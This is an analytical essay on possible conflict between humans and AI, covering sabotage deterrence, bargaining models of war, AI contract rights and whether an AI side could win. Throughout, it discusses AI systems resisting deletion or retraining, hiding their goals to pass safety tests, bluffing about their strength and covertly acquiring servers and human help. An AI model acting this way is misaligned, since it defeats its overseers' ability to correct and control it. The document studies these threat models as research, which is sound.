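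Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think a vague threat can still work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody seems willing to test the threshold. The comparison is not quite fair, because everyone would notice a collapse of the power grid, whereas research becomes automated gradually. A foreign government would have to judge how much of the work inside a company people were still doing. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers.

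Sabotage might also fail to stop a determined rival. Developers who noticed that someone had tampered with a model could go back to an earlier copy. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In simulated AI races he has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects but never halted them. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives in to a threat of sabotage loses its AI programme, while a state that ignores the threat loses at most the same thing, so it may as well carry on.

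Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would be useful even if it only slowed a rival down, because protecting a project from sabotage uses up money and effort that could have gone into research. They add that a rival that pressed on would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to gain time, but it means accepting that the threat might not deter a rival. Abecassis argues that a state would probably have to threaten much more than the AI project to outweigh the prospect of ruling the world, and threats of that kind risk a wider war.

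The most serious worry is escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States reserved the right to answer a damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide that even limited sabotage was too dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, fear that if developers learned to protect their projects from everything short of missiles, states would have no threat milder than a missile strike. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

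Some people who do not share their solution agree with them on this point. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that foreign governments may be tempted into preventive conflict if they think the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rendall and colleagues explain why such fears could lead to war even if they were wrong. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. If a government believed a rival's AI was about to find its nuclear submarines, it might be quick to fire in a crisis. However, the political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such a search.

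Some alternatives rely less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry and defences resilient enough that the country does not have to win the race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint. Abecassis would keep deterrence but apply it much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where outsiders could see a violation. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes closest to the Terran position. It would forbid anyone to build a superintelligence and would allow narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. Unlike de Garis's Terrans, it calls for force to stop as soon as the threat is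 gone, and to target projects instead of exterminating the people who believe in them.

### Violence against AI projects

De Garis predicted that people would assassinate the heads of AI companies and set fire to robot factories before the war began. Some events of 2026 look like a milder form of this. In August, *Rising Tensions* (Gizchina, 2026) reported death threats and shootings aimed at American officials who had supported data centres. In Michigan, a township treasurer who had received death threats over a planned data centre broke down in tears at a public meeting and resigned. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described arrests at public meetings in September. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that protesters wrecked an AI laboratory the same month and left graffiti reading "Burn the Data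 Centers".

So de Garis was right that AI would provoke violence before it reached the level he was worried about, but he was less accurate about why. Much of the anger is about particular building projects, and residents can hate a nearby data centre without having any opinion on whether humans or machines should be dominant. They also have peaceful ways to oppose these projects, which more than 500 local governments had restricted by August, according to Gizchina. The attack on the laboratory fits his forecast better, and Wilkins connects it with growing fear of an AI doomsday. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) quotes experts who think that people can become desperate when they hear that AI is inevitable, which is much the same message de Garis has been giving audiences for decades.

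De Garis also expected surveillance, but in his story Terran governments spy on AI researchers in their homes, whereas the surveillance reported in 2026 was aimed at AI's opponents. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reported in June that police were searching social media for posts opposing AI data centres. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September that an AI company was preparing to monitor its opponents too. De Garis's war requires two organised camps that can each threaten the other with destruction. The opponents of AI in 2026 have no such organisation or power, and their quarrels with local officials and the police look more like the untidy mixture of old and new grievances that Goertzel expected.

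## Why humans and AI of similar power might fight

Suppose AI systems with their own goals became about as powerful as a large country and competed with people for electricity, computers and land. Most conflicts never become wars, so anyone who predicts a human–AI war has to explain why the two sides would fail to make a deal.

### The bargaining model of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) pointed out that war always leaves the two sides worse off than agreeing on the same outcome without fighting would. He imagined two people who can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they go to war instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average: $50 in expected winnings minus the $20 cost. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30, such as $50 each or $31 and $69.

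Goldstein takes a version of this model from the political scientist Robert Powell and applies it to humans and AI. Two sides, A and B, want the same resources, which add up to 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p. The war destroys a fraction d of the resources, and the winner takes the rest.

- Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A on average, so A will accept any share above that.
- Fighting is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to B, so B will accept any share above that.
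- B's minimum leaves A with at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the same as p(1 − d) + d.

A's share can therefore lie anywhere between p(1 − d) and p(1 − d) + d, a range of width d. (Goldstein's text gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the smallest share B will accept.) If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, A's share can be from 0.4 to 0.6. If A has a 90 percent chance of winning, the range is 0.72 to 0.92, which is just as wide. An imbalance of power gives the weaker side a worse deal, but it doesn't by itself cause a war.

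The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is narrower if one side has less to lose. In Fearon's model, war can harm one side more than the other, and an AI side might not care about ruined farmland or dead civilians. If each side is equally likely to win, and war would destroy a fifth of what humans value but nothing the AI side values, the range is only 0.1 wide.

The argument also assumes that neither side likes to gamble and that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks both assumptions are reasonable for states. Few leaders would risk their whole country on an even chance of losing it, and states can usually make an all-or-nothing dispute divisible by adding money or other concessions. These assumptions may fit AI systems less well. A system that cared only about completing a huge project might prefer an even chance of getting all the resources to a guaranteed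 half, if half was too little to finish the project. And if the dispute is about whether a company may replace a system's goals, there may be no compromise that the system would accept.

If these assumptions hold, there is always some deal that both sides prefer to war. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might still fight. The states may have different information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to mislead each other about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between humans and AI.

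### Disagreement about who would win

Each side bargains using its own estimate of who would win. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is a, B thinks A's chance is b, and war would destroy a fraction d of what they are dividing. A will demand at least a(1 − d) of the total, and B at least (1 − b)(1 − d). If a − b is greater than d/(1 − d), these demands add up to more than the total, so no deal can satisfy both sides.

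If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of the AI side's chance of winning differ by no more than 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points. If the AI side puts its chance at 60 percent and humans put it at 40 percent, each side demands at least 0.48 of the resources. These demands add up to 0.96, so a deal is possible. If the AI side's estimate rises to 70 percent, its minimum demand rises to 0.56, the total rises to 1.04, and no deal is possible.

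The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides can disagree about who would win without having a reason to fight. If it would destroy half of the resources, the limit on disagreement is 1, meaning that even two sides that were both certain of victory would do as well by splitting the resources equally. So if both sides understand that a war would be ruinous, a disagreement about who would win is not enough to make them fight. For overconfidence to cause an existential war, at least one side would also have to underestimate the damage.

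It is also hard to explain why rational sides would disagree. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. They can disagree if one knows something the other doesn't, but then they could avoid a war by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that they have reasons to lie. A state that seems stronger or more willing to fight can get a better deal, so its rivals can't simply take its word.

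An AI system under human control might have the opposite reason to lie, because its developers might retrain or delete it if it revealed how capable it was or what it wanted. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude to see whether it would hide its goals during safety tests. The model decided to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed them. A system that had hidden its strength would find it hard to bargain later, because the most convincing way to prove that strength would be to use it.

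### How Goldstein's reasons look in 2026

Goldstein gives several reasons why the winner of a war between humans and AI would be unusually hard to predict. Some have held up better than others since his paper came out in July 2025.

Developers measure AI with benchmarks such as multiple-choice tests, and, as Goldstein points out, nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of military victory. Testers now have more relevant evidence than multiple-choice scores. According to Salib and Goldstein, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 that was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release publicly. This is direct evidence about a weapon that an AI side would probably use, but we can't infer from a model's ability to break into computers whether it could defeat a country. Measurement also seems to be falling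 behind, since METR warns that its tests can no longer reliably measure the best systems.

He is also still right that there has never been a human–AI war to learn from, and that the two sides would have very different strengths and weaknesses. Biological weapons, for example, would not harm software. The break-ins of 2026 show what a few AI agents can do to individual organisations, but we can infer little from them about how a coordinated campaign against a country would go.

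Two other reasons are that people cannot see how AI systems reach their decisions, and that these systems often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Amodei says the risk depends on how well developers can look inside a model, which suggests that they cannot yet see everything that matters. Anthropic's own investigation supports the second reason, since its models kept attacking real systems despite signs that they were no longer in a simulation.

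Goldstein's claim that AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds is less convincing. Computer chips work at that speed, but the agents in Anthropic's investigation spent many hours on their attacks. They can work faster than people and without sleep, which would matter in a war, but nothing in their record suggests that they could plan a campaign almost instantly.

All of this makes the outcome hard to predict, but two sides can both be uncertain and still agree on the odds. Goldstein recognises this and gives three reasons why humans and AI would disagree about them. The first is that they may analyse evidence in very different ways. That is possible, but today's language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may share more of our methods and mistakes than he expects.

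He also expects people to be overconfident, because many doubt that AI could ever be more than an obedient tool. If humans were certain of victory and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, an AI side that gave itself even a 26 percent chance of winning would reject any offer humans were willing to make. The belief that AI can't act for itself has become harder to defend now that AI agents can do a day's skilled work and break into companies. People may still be too confident that they could switch such systems off.

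His remaining reason is that an AI might bluff. I. J. Good's "docile" machine would have no reason to, but a misaligned one would. This is the best of the three reasons, because better tests would not remove the incentive to cheat on them. Developers do have one advantage over military planners facing an enemy general, which is that they can make a thousand copies of a model and see how each one behaves, at least until it escapes their control.

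Even so, these are reasons to think war more likely, but they don't establish how likely it is. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Many pairs of rivals misjudge each other without fighting, and on its account, which pairs go to war is a matter of chance.

### Limits on war and the stag hunt

Two sides that agree about their odds of winning may still fight if they can't trust each other. A power shift is one source of distrust, since an AI side that expects to be much stronger next year cannot easily make a believable promise to keep this year's terms. Goldstein describes another commitment problem, which could turn a small war into a total one.

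Most wars have limits, even between bitter enemies. In the Korean War, the United States and China fought in Korea but did not try to conquer each other's territory. The economist Thomas Schelling explained such limits with the idea of a *focal point*, an option that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose it. If people can win a prize by all guessing the same positive number, without talking to each other, they tend to choose 1. In war, coastlines, borders, and the distinctions between nuclear and conventional weapons or between soldiers and civilians can serve as focal points.

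Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to do so. In each cell below, the first number is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI side's.

| | AI side wages total war | AI side shows restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans wage total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Humans show restraint** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

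Suppose humans think the AI side will show restraint with probability q. Restraint is worth 0.4q to them on average, while total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.2q. Restraint is better only if q is greater than 0.5, and the same is true for the AI side. Both would prefer a limited war, but if each thinks the other is more likely than not to wage total war, both will wage it.

Focal points can give the two sides the confidence they need, but Goldstein expects most of the familiar ones to be missing. Every AI system might be able to fight, so there might be no AI civilians for humans to spare in exchange for the safety of human civilians. A ban on biological weapons would restrain only the AI side, because germs are no use against machines. Data centres may be inside cities, where attacking them could kill many people. Armies lose strength as they move further from home, but Goldstein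 sees no clear equivalent for AI, so distance would matter less.

He may exaggerate how little the two sides would have in common. AI systems also depend on physical places, because they run in buildings and need chips and electricity. If both sides depended on the same power stations, both would gain from leaving them alone. AI systems that have read about the Geneva Conventions would also know which limits people expect, and they would probably guess the number 1 too. Enforcing such limits would be harder, because each side would need a way to answer a violation in kind. If the AI side destroyed a city, humans could destroy a data centre, but that might be only a minor loss if the programs had copies elsewhere.

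The lack of focal points also affects whether war starts. Goldstein's payoffs match the bargaining model at even odds if limited war destroys a fifth of the resources and total war destroys four-fifths. If both sides foresaw a total war, they would have a very wide range of deals to choose from, and no disagreement about the odds of winning could eliminate it. The danger would be greater if both expected a limited war, started one because they disagreed about who would win, and then could not find a point at which to stop. Even rational sides could then end up in a total war that neither would have chosen.

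### Making the two sides easier to reconcile

Most of Goldstein's remedies correspond to the problems he describes. Better tests of military abilities, war games and research into how AI systems work could reduce disagreements about the odds. Limits on the growth of AI capabilities could prevent dangerous power shifts. To create focal points, people could make AI more like themselves, for example by keeping civilian and military systems separate or by giving AI systems physical bodies. He also suggests creating an AI state somewhere like Antarctica, so that a conflict could be about its borders instead of everything at once. He borrows another idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, which is to publish a "price list" that matches each human city with a computing centre that humans would destroy in return.

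The tests and war games would be useful even if no war came. The AI state is much harder to imagine, because people would have to give land and computers to a possible enemy, and the AI side would have to keep things it valued there even though it could spread them around the world. A list matching each attack with a retaliation, such as a computing centre for a city, would be easier to arrange, but it would deter an AI side only if losing the centre hurt it about as much as losing the city hurt humans.

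Goldstein also suggests making it harder for AI systems to join forces. Schelling observed that twenty people can fail to overpower one man with six bullets if they cannot coordinate their attack. Developers might therefore build AI systems with very different designs, or governments might make them strongly attached to particular countries. This could prevent a united rebellion, but it would also make peace harder to negotiate, because nobody could commit all the AI systems to an agreement.

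His last proposal relies on the finding that democracies almost never fight one another. AI systems might join existing democracies or form a new one. But the evidence comes entirely from human democracies, where voters cannot make many copies of themselves before an election, as AI systems might.

### Property and contract rights for AI

The most developed proposal comes from Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, who argue that people should let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. The purpose is to keep humans safe. Salib and Goldstein do not argue that AI is conscious or deserves these rights, which companies also have.

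Their argument begins with current law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. A company has good reason to delete or retrain a misaligned system, because a better-aligned replacement would make it more money. The system has good reason to resist, and the police and the government would side with the company. Each side therefore has an incentive to strike first and hard enough that the other cannot recover. Salib and Goldstein represent this with the following payoffs, again listing the humans' first.

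| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI side face a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI side leaves humans alone, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If the AI side attacks, humans get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI side, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

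The argument depends on these payoffs, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes one in which humans either trust an AI system or try to shut it down first, and the system either cooperates or fights. If the system has a net incentive to seize control, conflict is the only stable outcome, but without that incentive peace can be stable too. The threat of a human attack strengthens this incentive, so people could cause the conflict they were trying to prevent.

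Salib and Goldstein argue that a simple right not to be deleted would not be enough. The right would benefit AI systems at their owners' expense, so the systems might expect people to take it away as soon as it became inconvenient. It could also fail even if people meant to honor it. With the payoffs above, humans could exploit an AI system but give it 1,500 of the 5,000 they would otherwise have kept. The AI would then do better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and humans would still have 3,500. But if a successful attack were worth only 3,999 to humans, they could not give the AI the 1,000 it needed and still keep the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

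Contracts are different because both sides can gain from them. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers, and either party could go to court if the other cheated. A contract never to go to war would not work, because a war might leave no court to enforce it. Instead, Salib and Goldstein want the two sides to make so many small deals that war is no longer worth it. In their example, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking.

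This calculation assumes that trade will continue and that future gains count as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that if the two sides cared less about the future, they would generally just need more deals. But if the chance of trade ending after each deal were more than about 1 in 1,667, no number of deals would bring the expected total to 5,000. These figures are only illustrations, but in general a side that expects trade to end soon has less reason to keep the peace now.

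Even with contract rights, the two sides would need to trust each other, because the rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which peace and mutual attack are both stable. If lasting trade is worth only slightly more than 5,000 to each side, each must be almost certain that the other will cooperate. If it is worth 6,000, each must think cooperation is more than 50 percent likely, and if it is worth 10,000, about 17 percent is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights while AI is still weak, because a gesture that requires sacrifice would be more convincing than a promise.

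Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade encourages peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment in Israel, people who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies that found the opposite. But all of this evidence is about people, who need food, work and customers in ways that an AI system might not.

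Salib and Goldstein answer that AI could benefit from trading with people even if it were better than them at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might pay an accountant $300 to spend an hour on her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she could earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI system that was short of computing power might pay people to maintain its machines to free its chips for something more valuable.

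This works only if human labour doesn't use up whatever the AI system is short of. People need energy to live, but not AI chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy were scarce, the AI system might prefer to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". An AI system strong enough to win with almost no losses, and that needed nothing from humans, would also have no reason to respect the arrangement. Their proposal therefore applies to AI systems in the middle range of power, and could fail once humans lost their leverage.

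Rights might even speed up that loss, because AI systems could use their earnings to buy weapons or make themselves more capable. Salib and Goldstein would forbid them to do either without human oversight, and would not give them rights to privacy, reproduction or self-improvement. They also argue that rights could only delay a conflict, because war would be almost certain without them. But this assumes that humans and AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they could have lived in peace without these rights, granting the rights could create a danger.

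Agreements between humans and AI systems would also be hard to enforce. Courts can make a bank keep its promises because the state is stronger than the bank. If an AI side were as strong as the state, courts could not simply force it to pay what it owed, and its main reason to obey would be to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein think the law would still help by showing each side what to expect from the other, much as a focal point does. That seems plausible while AI systems are weak enough for courts to enforce rulings against them, and it would be better to establish the habit of following the law then than during a crisis.

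### Whether the two sides would behave like states

The bargaining model treats humanity and AI as single rational decision-makers, but perhaps neither is one. Fearon says "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject, and he acknowledges that leaders often start wars because other people will suffer the consequences. AI companies could have similar incentives. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company gets most of the benefit from shutting down a misaligned system, while everyone shares the risk that the system will fight back.

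They defend treating AI as one actor because copies of the same system, with the same goals, might act together. They also think the first AGI might discourage investment in others. The point about copies is reasonable, but it is harder to believe that only one kind of AGI will exist while several companies are racing to build it. Systems from rival developers might have as little in common with each other as with us, and some might even help humans against the rest.

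Goldstein responds to doubts about rationality by calling his model a worst case, in the sense that war could happen even if both sides played their best strategies. Mistakes and prejudice could make war more likely, for example if politicians blamed AI for unemployment and attacked it to distract voters. But irrationality could also make war less likely. If training gave a system a strong aversion to killing, it might refuse to fight even when fighting would serve its other goals. Developers are trying to produce such a system, but the bargaining model can't be used to predict whether they will succeed.

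A more hopeful objection is that AI might be much better than states at making deals. A government can't let its enemies read its leaders' minds, but an AI system could let people inspect its code, test copies of it or even change its goals so that it wanted to keep a promise. If so, the secrets and distrust that cause human wars might matter much less.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cautions that more capable AI may not prevent bargaining failures by default, because bargaining often fails when each side could share information but benefits from hiding it. An AI system that let people inspect it might reveal how to defeat it. Inspection would also help only if people understood what they found and knew that the copy they had tested was the same as the ones running elsewhere.

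Even if AI systems were completely open with humans, they would still have to trust humans in return. Humans cannot prove their intentions by sharing source code, and a government that promised to respect AI systems' rights could lose the next election to a party that had promised to delete the systems.

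## Whether the conflict would be one-sided

"One-sided" can describe who wins a war, how much the winner loses, or what happens to the losers. The Soviet Union completely defeated Germany in 1945, but about 27 million Soviet citizens had died by then, and most Germans survived. AI could be certain to defeat humanity and still suffer heavy losses, or it could win with almost no losses and leave most people alive.

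The conflict could also be one-sided in the humans' favour, and if it began today it probably would be. AI agents run on computers that companies own, in buildings that people can enter. But winning might still seriously disrupt ordinary life, much of which depends on the same computers and networks.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, AI controlled robots and drones as well as water and power systems. Many participants thought current capabilities would be insufficient for a response. They said an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker really was a rogue AI, because it had already spread through so many systems. They also wanted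 to know who was responsible before choosing a response, since the measures they favoured against China were incompatible with those they favoured against terrorists or a machine. The designers had decided in advance how far the agents would spread, so the exercise is better evidence of how unprepared the government is than of how likely such an attack is.

### The case that a superintelligence would win easily

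The best-known argument for an easy AI victory is about superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that a superintelligence could defeat humans as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. They also compare such a war to cavalry from 1825 fighting a modern army.

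Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and sets out their reasons. A superintelligence could find strategies and technologies that no human can foresee. It could store far more information than a person, copy itself in minutes and avoid some human irrationality. The switches in computer chips are also much faster than neurons, so it could in principle think thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, it could do about 19 years' worth of thinking while a government spent a week discussing its response.

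In both comparisons, the stronger side starts with the resources it needs to win, but nobody knows what resources an AI side would have at the start of a war. Chess players start with the same pieces, and the best program in the world would lose to a competent amateur if it started with only a king and a few pawns. The modern army would beat the cavalry because it has tanks and aircraft. If its officers arrived in 1825 with only their knowledge, they would need years and a lot of local help to build a tank.

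On Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares pointed out that humanity began "naked in the savannah" and worked its way up to making computer chips. A machine with the same abilities to do science, invent things and build infrastructure could also acquire what it lacked. This is a good reply to the view that a mind inside a computer could never become powerful. But humans took many thousands of years, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly a machine could do it or whether people would have time to respond.

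A contributor to a discussion on the newsletter Understanding AI argued that the need for physical experiments would limit what even fast-thinking AIs could achieve, using the example of a million AIs designing a rocket at a hundred times human speed. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to get around this limit by relying on simulations, extracting more information from existing data, designing its technology to work despite remaining uncertainty, and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that it would make revolutionary technology easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

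Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their argument with a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, makes itself superintelligent and eventually covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. Kraus points out that people could strengthen every barrier that Sable gets past. AI companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten their security, and simple AI systems could monitor the more capable ones. The story also requires people to be remarkably careless, since Sable's developers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI even during a plague that lasts for years.

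In the story, intelligence agencies always blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks, whereas investigators worked out that AI agents carried out the break-ins of 2026. Sable is also extraordinarily skilled from the start, able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But proving a theorem would not give an AI control of a laboratory or a power plant.

The gap between skill and power may not last. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Altman said that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" and developing faster than people could anticipate. If people keep giving them more access to money, laboratories and machinery, their power could grow quickly even if they became no more intelligent.

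A superintelligence might also face opposition from other AI systems. Kraus suggests there could be billions of capable agents by the time it appears, and that many of them might want to stop any single agent from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these agents to cooperate with one another and exclude us, because nobody will know how to keep them on our side. Kraus replies that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent this. Even an AI with strange goals could have a reason to resist a rival that meant to take everything, although it might prefer to bargain for a share.

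### Winning by numbers

In 2022 the writer Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He supposed that the first such system would appear around 2036 and could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer.

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could also research how to run more copies on each one.

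The number of AI copies depends on how much computing power each one needs. If each needed ten times as much as Karnofsky assumed, there would still be tens of millions of copies, more than any army has soldiers. His date may also be too late, since AI agents already do a day's skilled work in some fields.

Karnofsky's other assumptions matter more. He stipulated that the copies would all try to overthrow humanity and would work together, because he wanted to know what would happen if they did. Systems from rival developers might not cooperate. He also treated the copies as remote office workers. A hundred million of them could do enormous damage if they turned against their employers, but they could not occupy a city or repair a bombed power station. They would first need robots, weapons or human allies, and places to run their software where nobody could switch it off.

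Karnofsky thought AI systems could get these things. They might persuade, pay or threaten people to rent property and servers for them, or hide their activities on their owners' computers. They could also behave well until they saw a real chance of winning, as rebels often do. This makes it more plausible that humans could miss the danger, but the conspiracy would be hard to maintain because hundreds of millions of copies would have to keep the same secret while people tested, retrained and replaced them.

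### What AI still needs from people

Data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and people still do most of the physical work involved. An article in Understanding AI noted that few if any robots had the agility to repair overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables. Making new chips requires mines, factories and transport, which also depend on people. War would increase the need for human labour, since power lines and factories would be among the first targets.

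An AI side might persuade people to do this work. One reader of the article objected that humans are not a safe barrier, because an industry already persuades many people to believe and act on falsehoods. Another replied that most movements built on such beliefs consist of true believers who enjoy each other's company, and wondered whether software could create one from nothing. An AI might not need a movement, since a repair crew needs only a normal work order and payment.

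Paying people would work only while they did not know who was paying them, or did not mind. An article in The Spectator points out that a machine that had to trick, bribe or frighten us would be showing its weakness, because we could still switch it off. Soares told the magazine that some people would "gleefully" give AI the tools it needed. The article gives the example of Elon Musk, who wanted to build billions of robots and connect them to the internet. Soares is right that companies do not need an AI to trick them into automating factories, because they expect automation to make them money. But an AI that went to war before companies had built and deployed the robots would have to fight without them.

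Humans depend on machines too. Modern cities rely on computers to distribute electricity, water and food, so a long breakdown could kill many people. But people can live without electricity, as nearly everyone did until recently, while a data centre without grid power can run only as long as its backup supply lasts. An AI side that wanted to cut off a country's power would have to protect its own. This gives humans a real advantage for now, although using it could do people great harm.

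Some sceptics doubt that AI would ever become an opponent. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in a 2024 interview that AI will remain subservient, however intelligent it becomes, because humans set its goals (cited in Mohseni, 2026, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*). But the models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 were working on tasks that humans had set, and they still did things that nobody wanted. LeCun's argument also concerns whether AI would fight, so it doesn't help predict who would win if it did.

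### How much leverage humans need

Mohseni models how humans' bargaining position changes as AI becomes less dependent on them. In the model, humans get a share x of resources and the AI side gets 1 − x. Humans need only a share x_h, less than the whole, to be as well off as they were before AI, because AI makes resources more productive.

For calculations, Mohseni sets human welfare to 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources that humans hold and s is the productivity of those resources. Before AI, humans held everything (x = 1) and productivity was 1. The share at which they are exactly as well off as before, x_h, is therefore 1/s. If AI makes resources four times as productive, x_h is 0.25.

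Two other quantities measure human leverage:

- θ (theta) is the AI side's independence, meaning the share of its output that it would keep without human help. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing without humans, and at θ = 1 it does not need them at all.
- γ (gamma) is the damage that humans could do to the AI side if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most that it could produce.

Suppose the AI side does not care about humans. If it leaves them a share x large enough to keep them working, it produces 1 − x of its maximum output. If it makes no deal, it can use all the resources but produces only θ, and it loses a further γ in the conflict. It will prefer the deal only if 1 − x > θ − γ, which means x < 1 − θ + γ. Humans can be at least as well off as before only if x_h is below that limit.

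The table uses x_h = 0.25 and supposes that humans need a share of only 0.1 to keep working.

| Independence (θ) | Damage humans can do (γ) | Limit on the humans' share (1 − θ + γ) | Can humans get more than 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.21 | No |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |

When θ is 0.7, human help adds enough to cover the share that humans need. When θ is 0.8, it does not, so a deal also requires that humans can threaten to do enough damage. With γ = 0.1 they can, but the AI side would be better off if humans did not exist, because it could produce 0.8 alone and a deal that gives humans a quarter of the resources leaves it with only 0.75. It accepts the deal to avoid a damaging fight, so the relationship is based on deterrence.

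Capability alone does not change the result when γ is 0. An AI side that is a thousand times as productive gains a thousand times as much from human help, but it can also produce a thousand times as much without it. Capability has more effect on γ itself, because γ is a fraction of output. If the AI side's output grows tenfold while the damage humans can do stays the same, γ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the deterrent in the table is no longer sufficient.

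Even when the limit is high enough, humans may not get a good deal. An AI side with overwhelming bargaining power would offer them only enough to keep them working, provided they would accept it. Suppose θ is 0.7 and a conflict would cost humans half of their pre-AI welfare. A share of 0.1 would leave them with about 52 percent of that welfare. They would be slightly better off accepting this than fighting, so the outcome could be peaceful but extremely one-sided.

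Some people would also have more leverage over an AI side than others. If it could buy what it needed from any of several identical groups, they would undercut one another until each got no more than it would have had without a deal. A company or country that was the only source of advanced chips could get much more. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small elite that controls such a resource stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else has to rely on the AI's goodwill much earlier. If this is right, AI's dependence on chip factories could protect their owners long after it stopped protecting anyone else.

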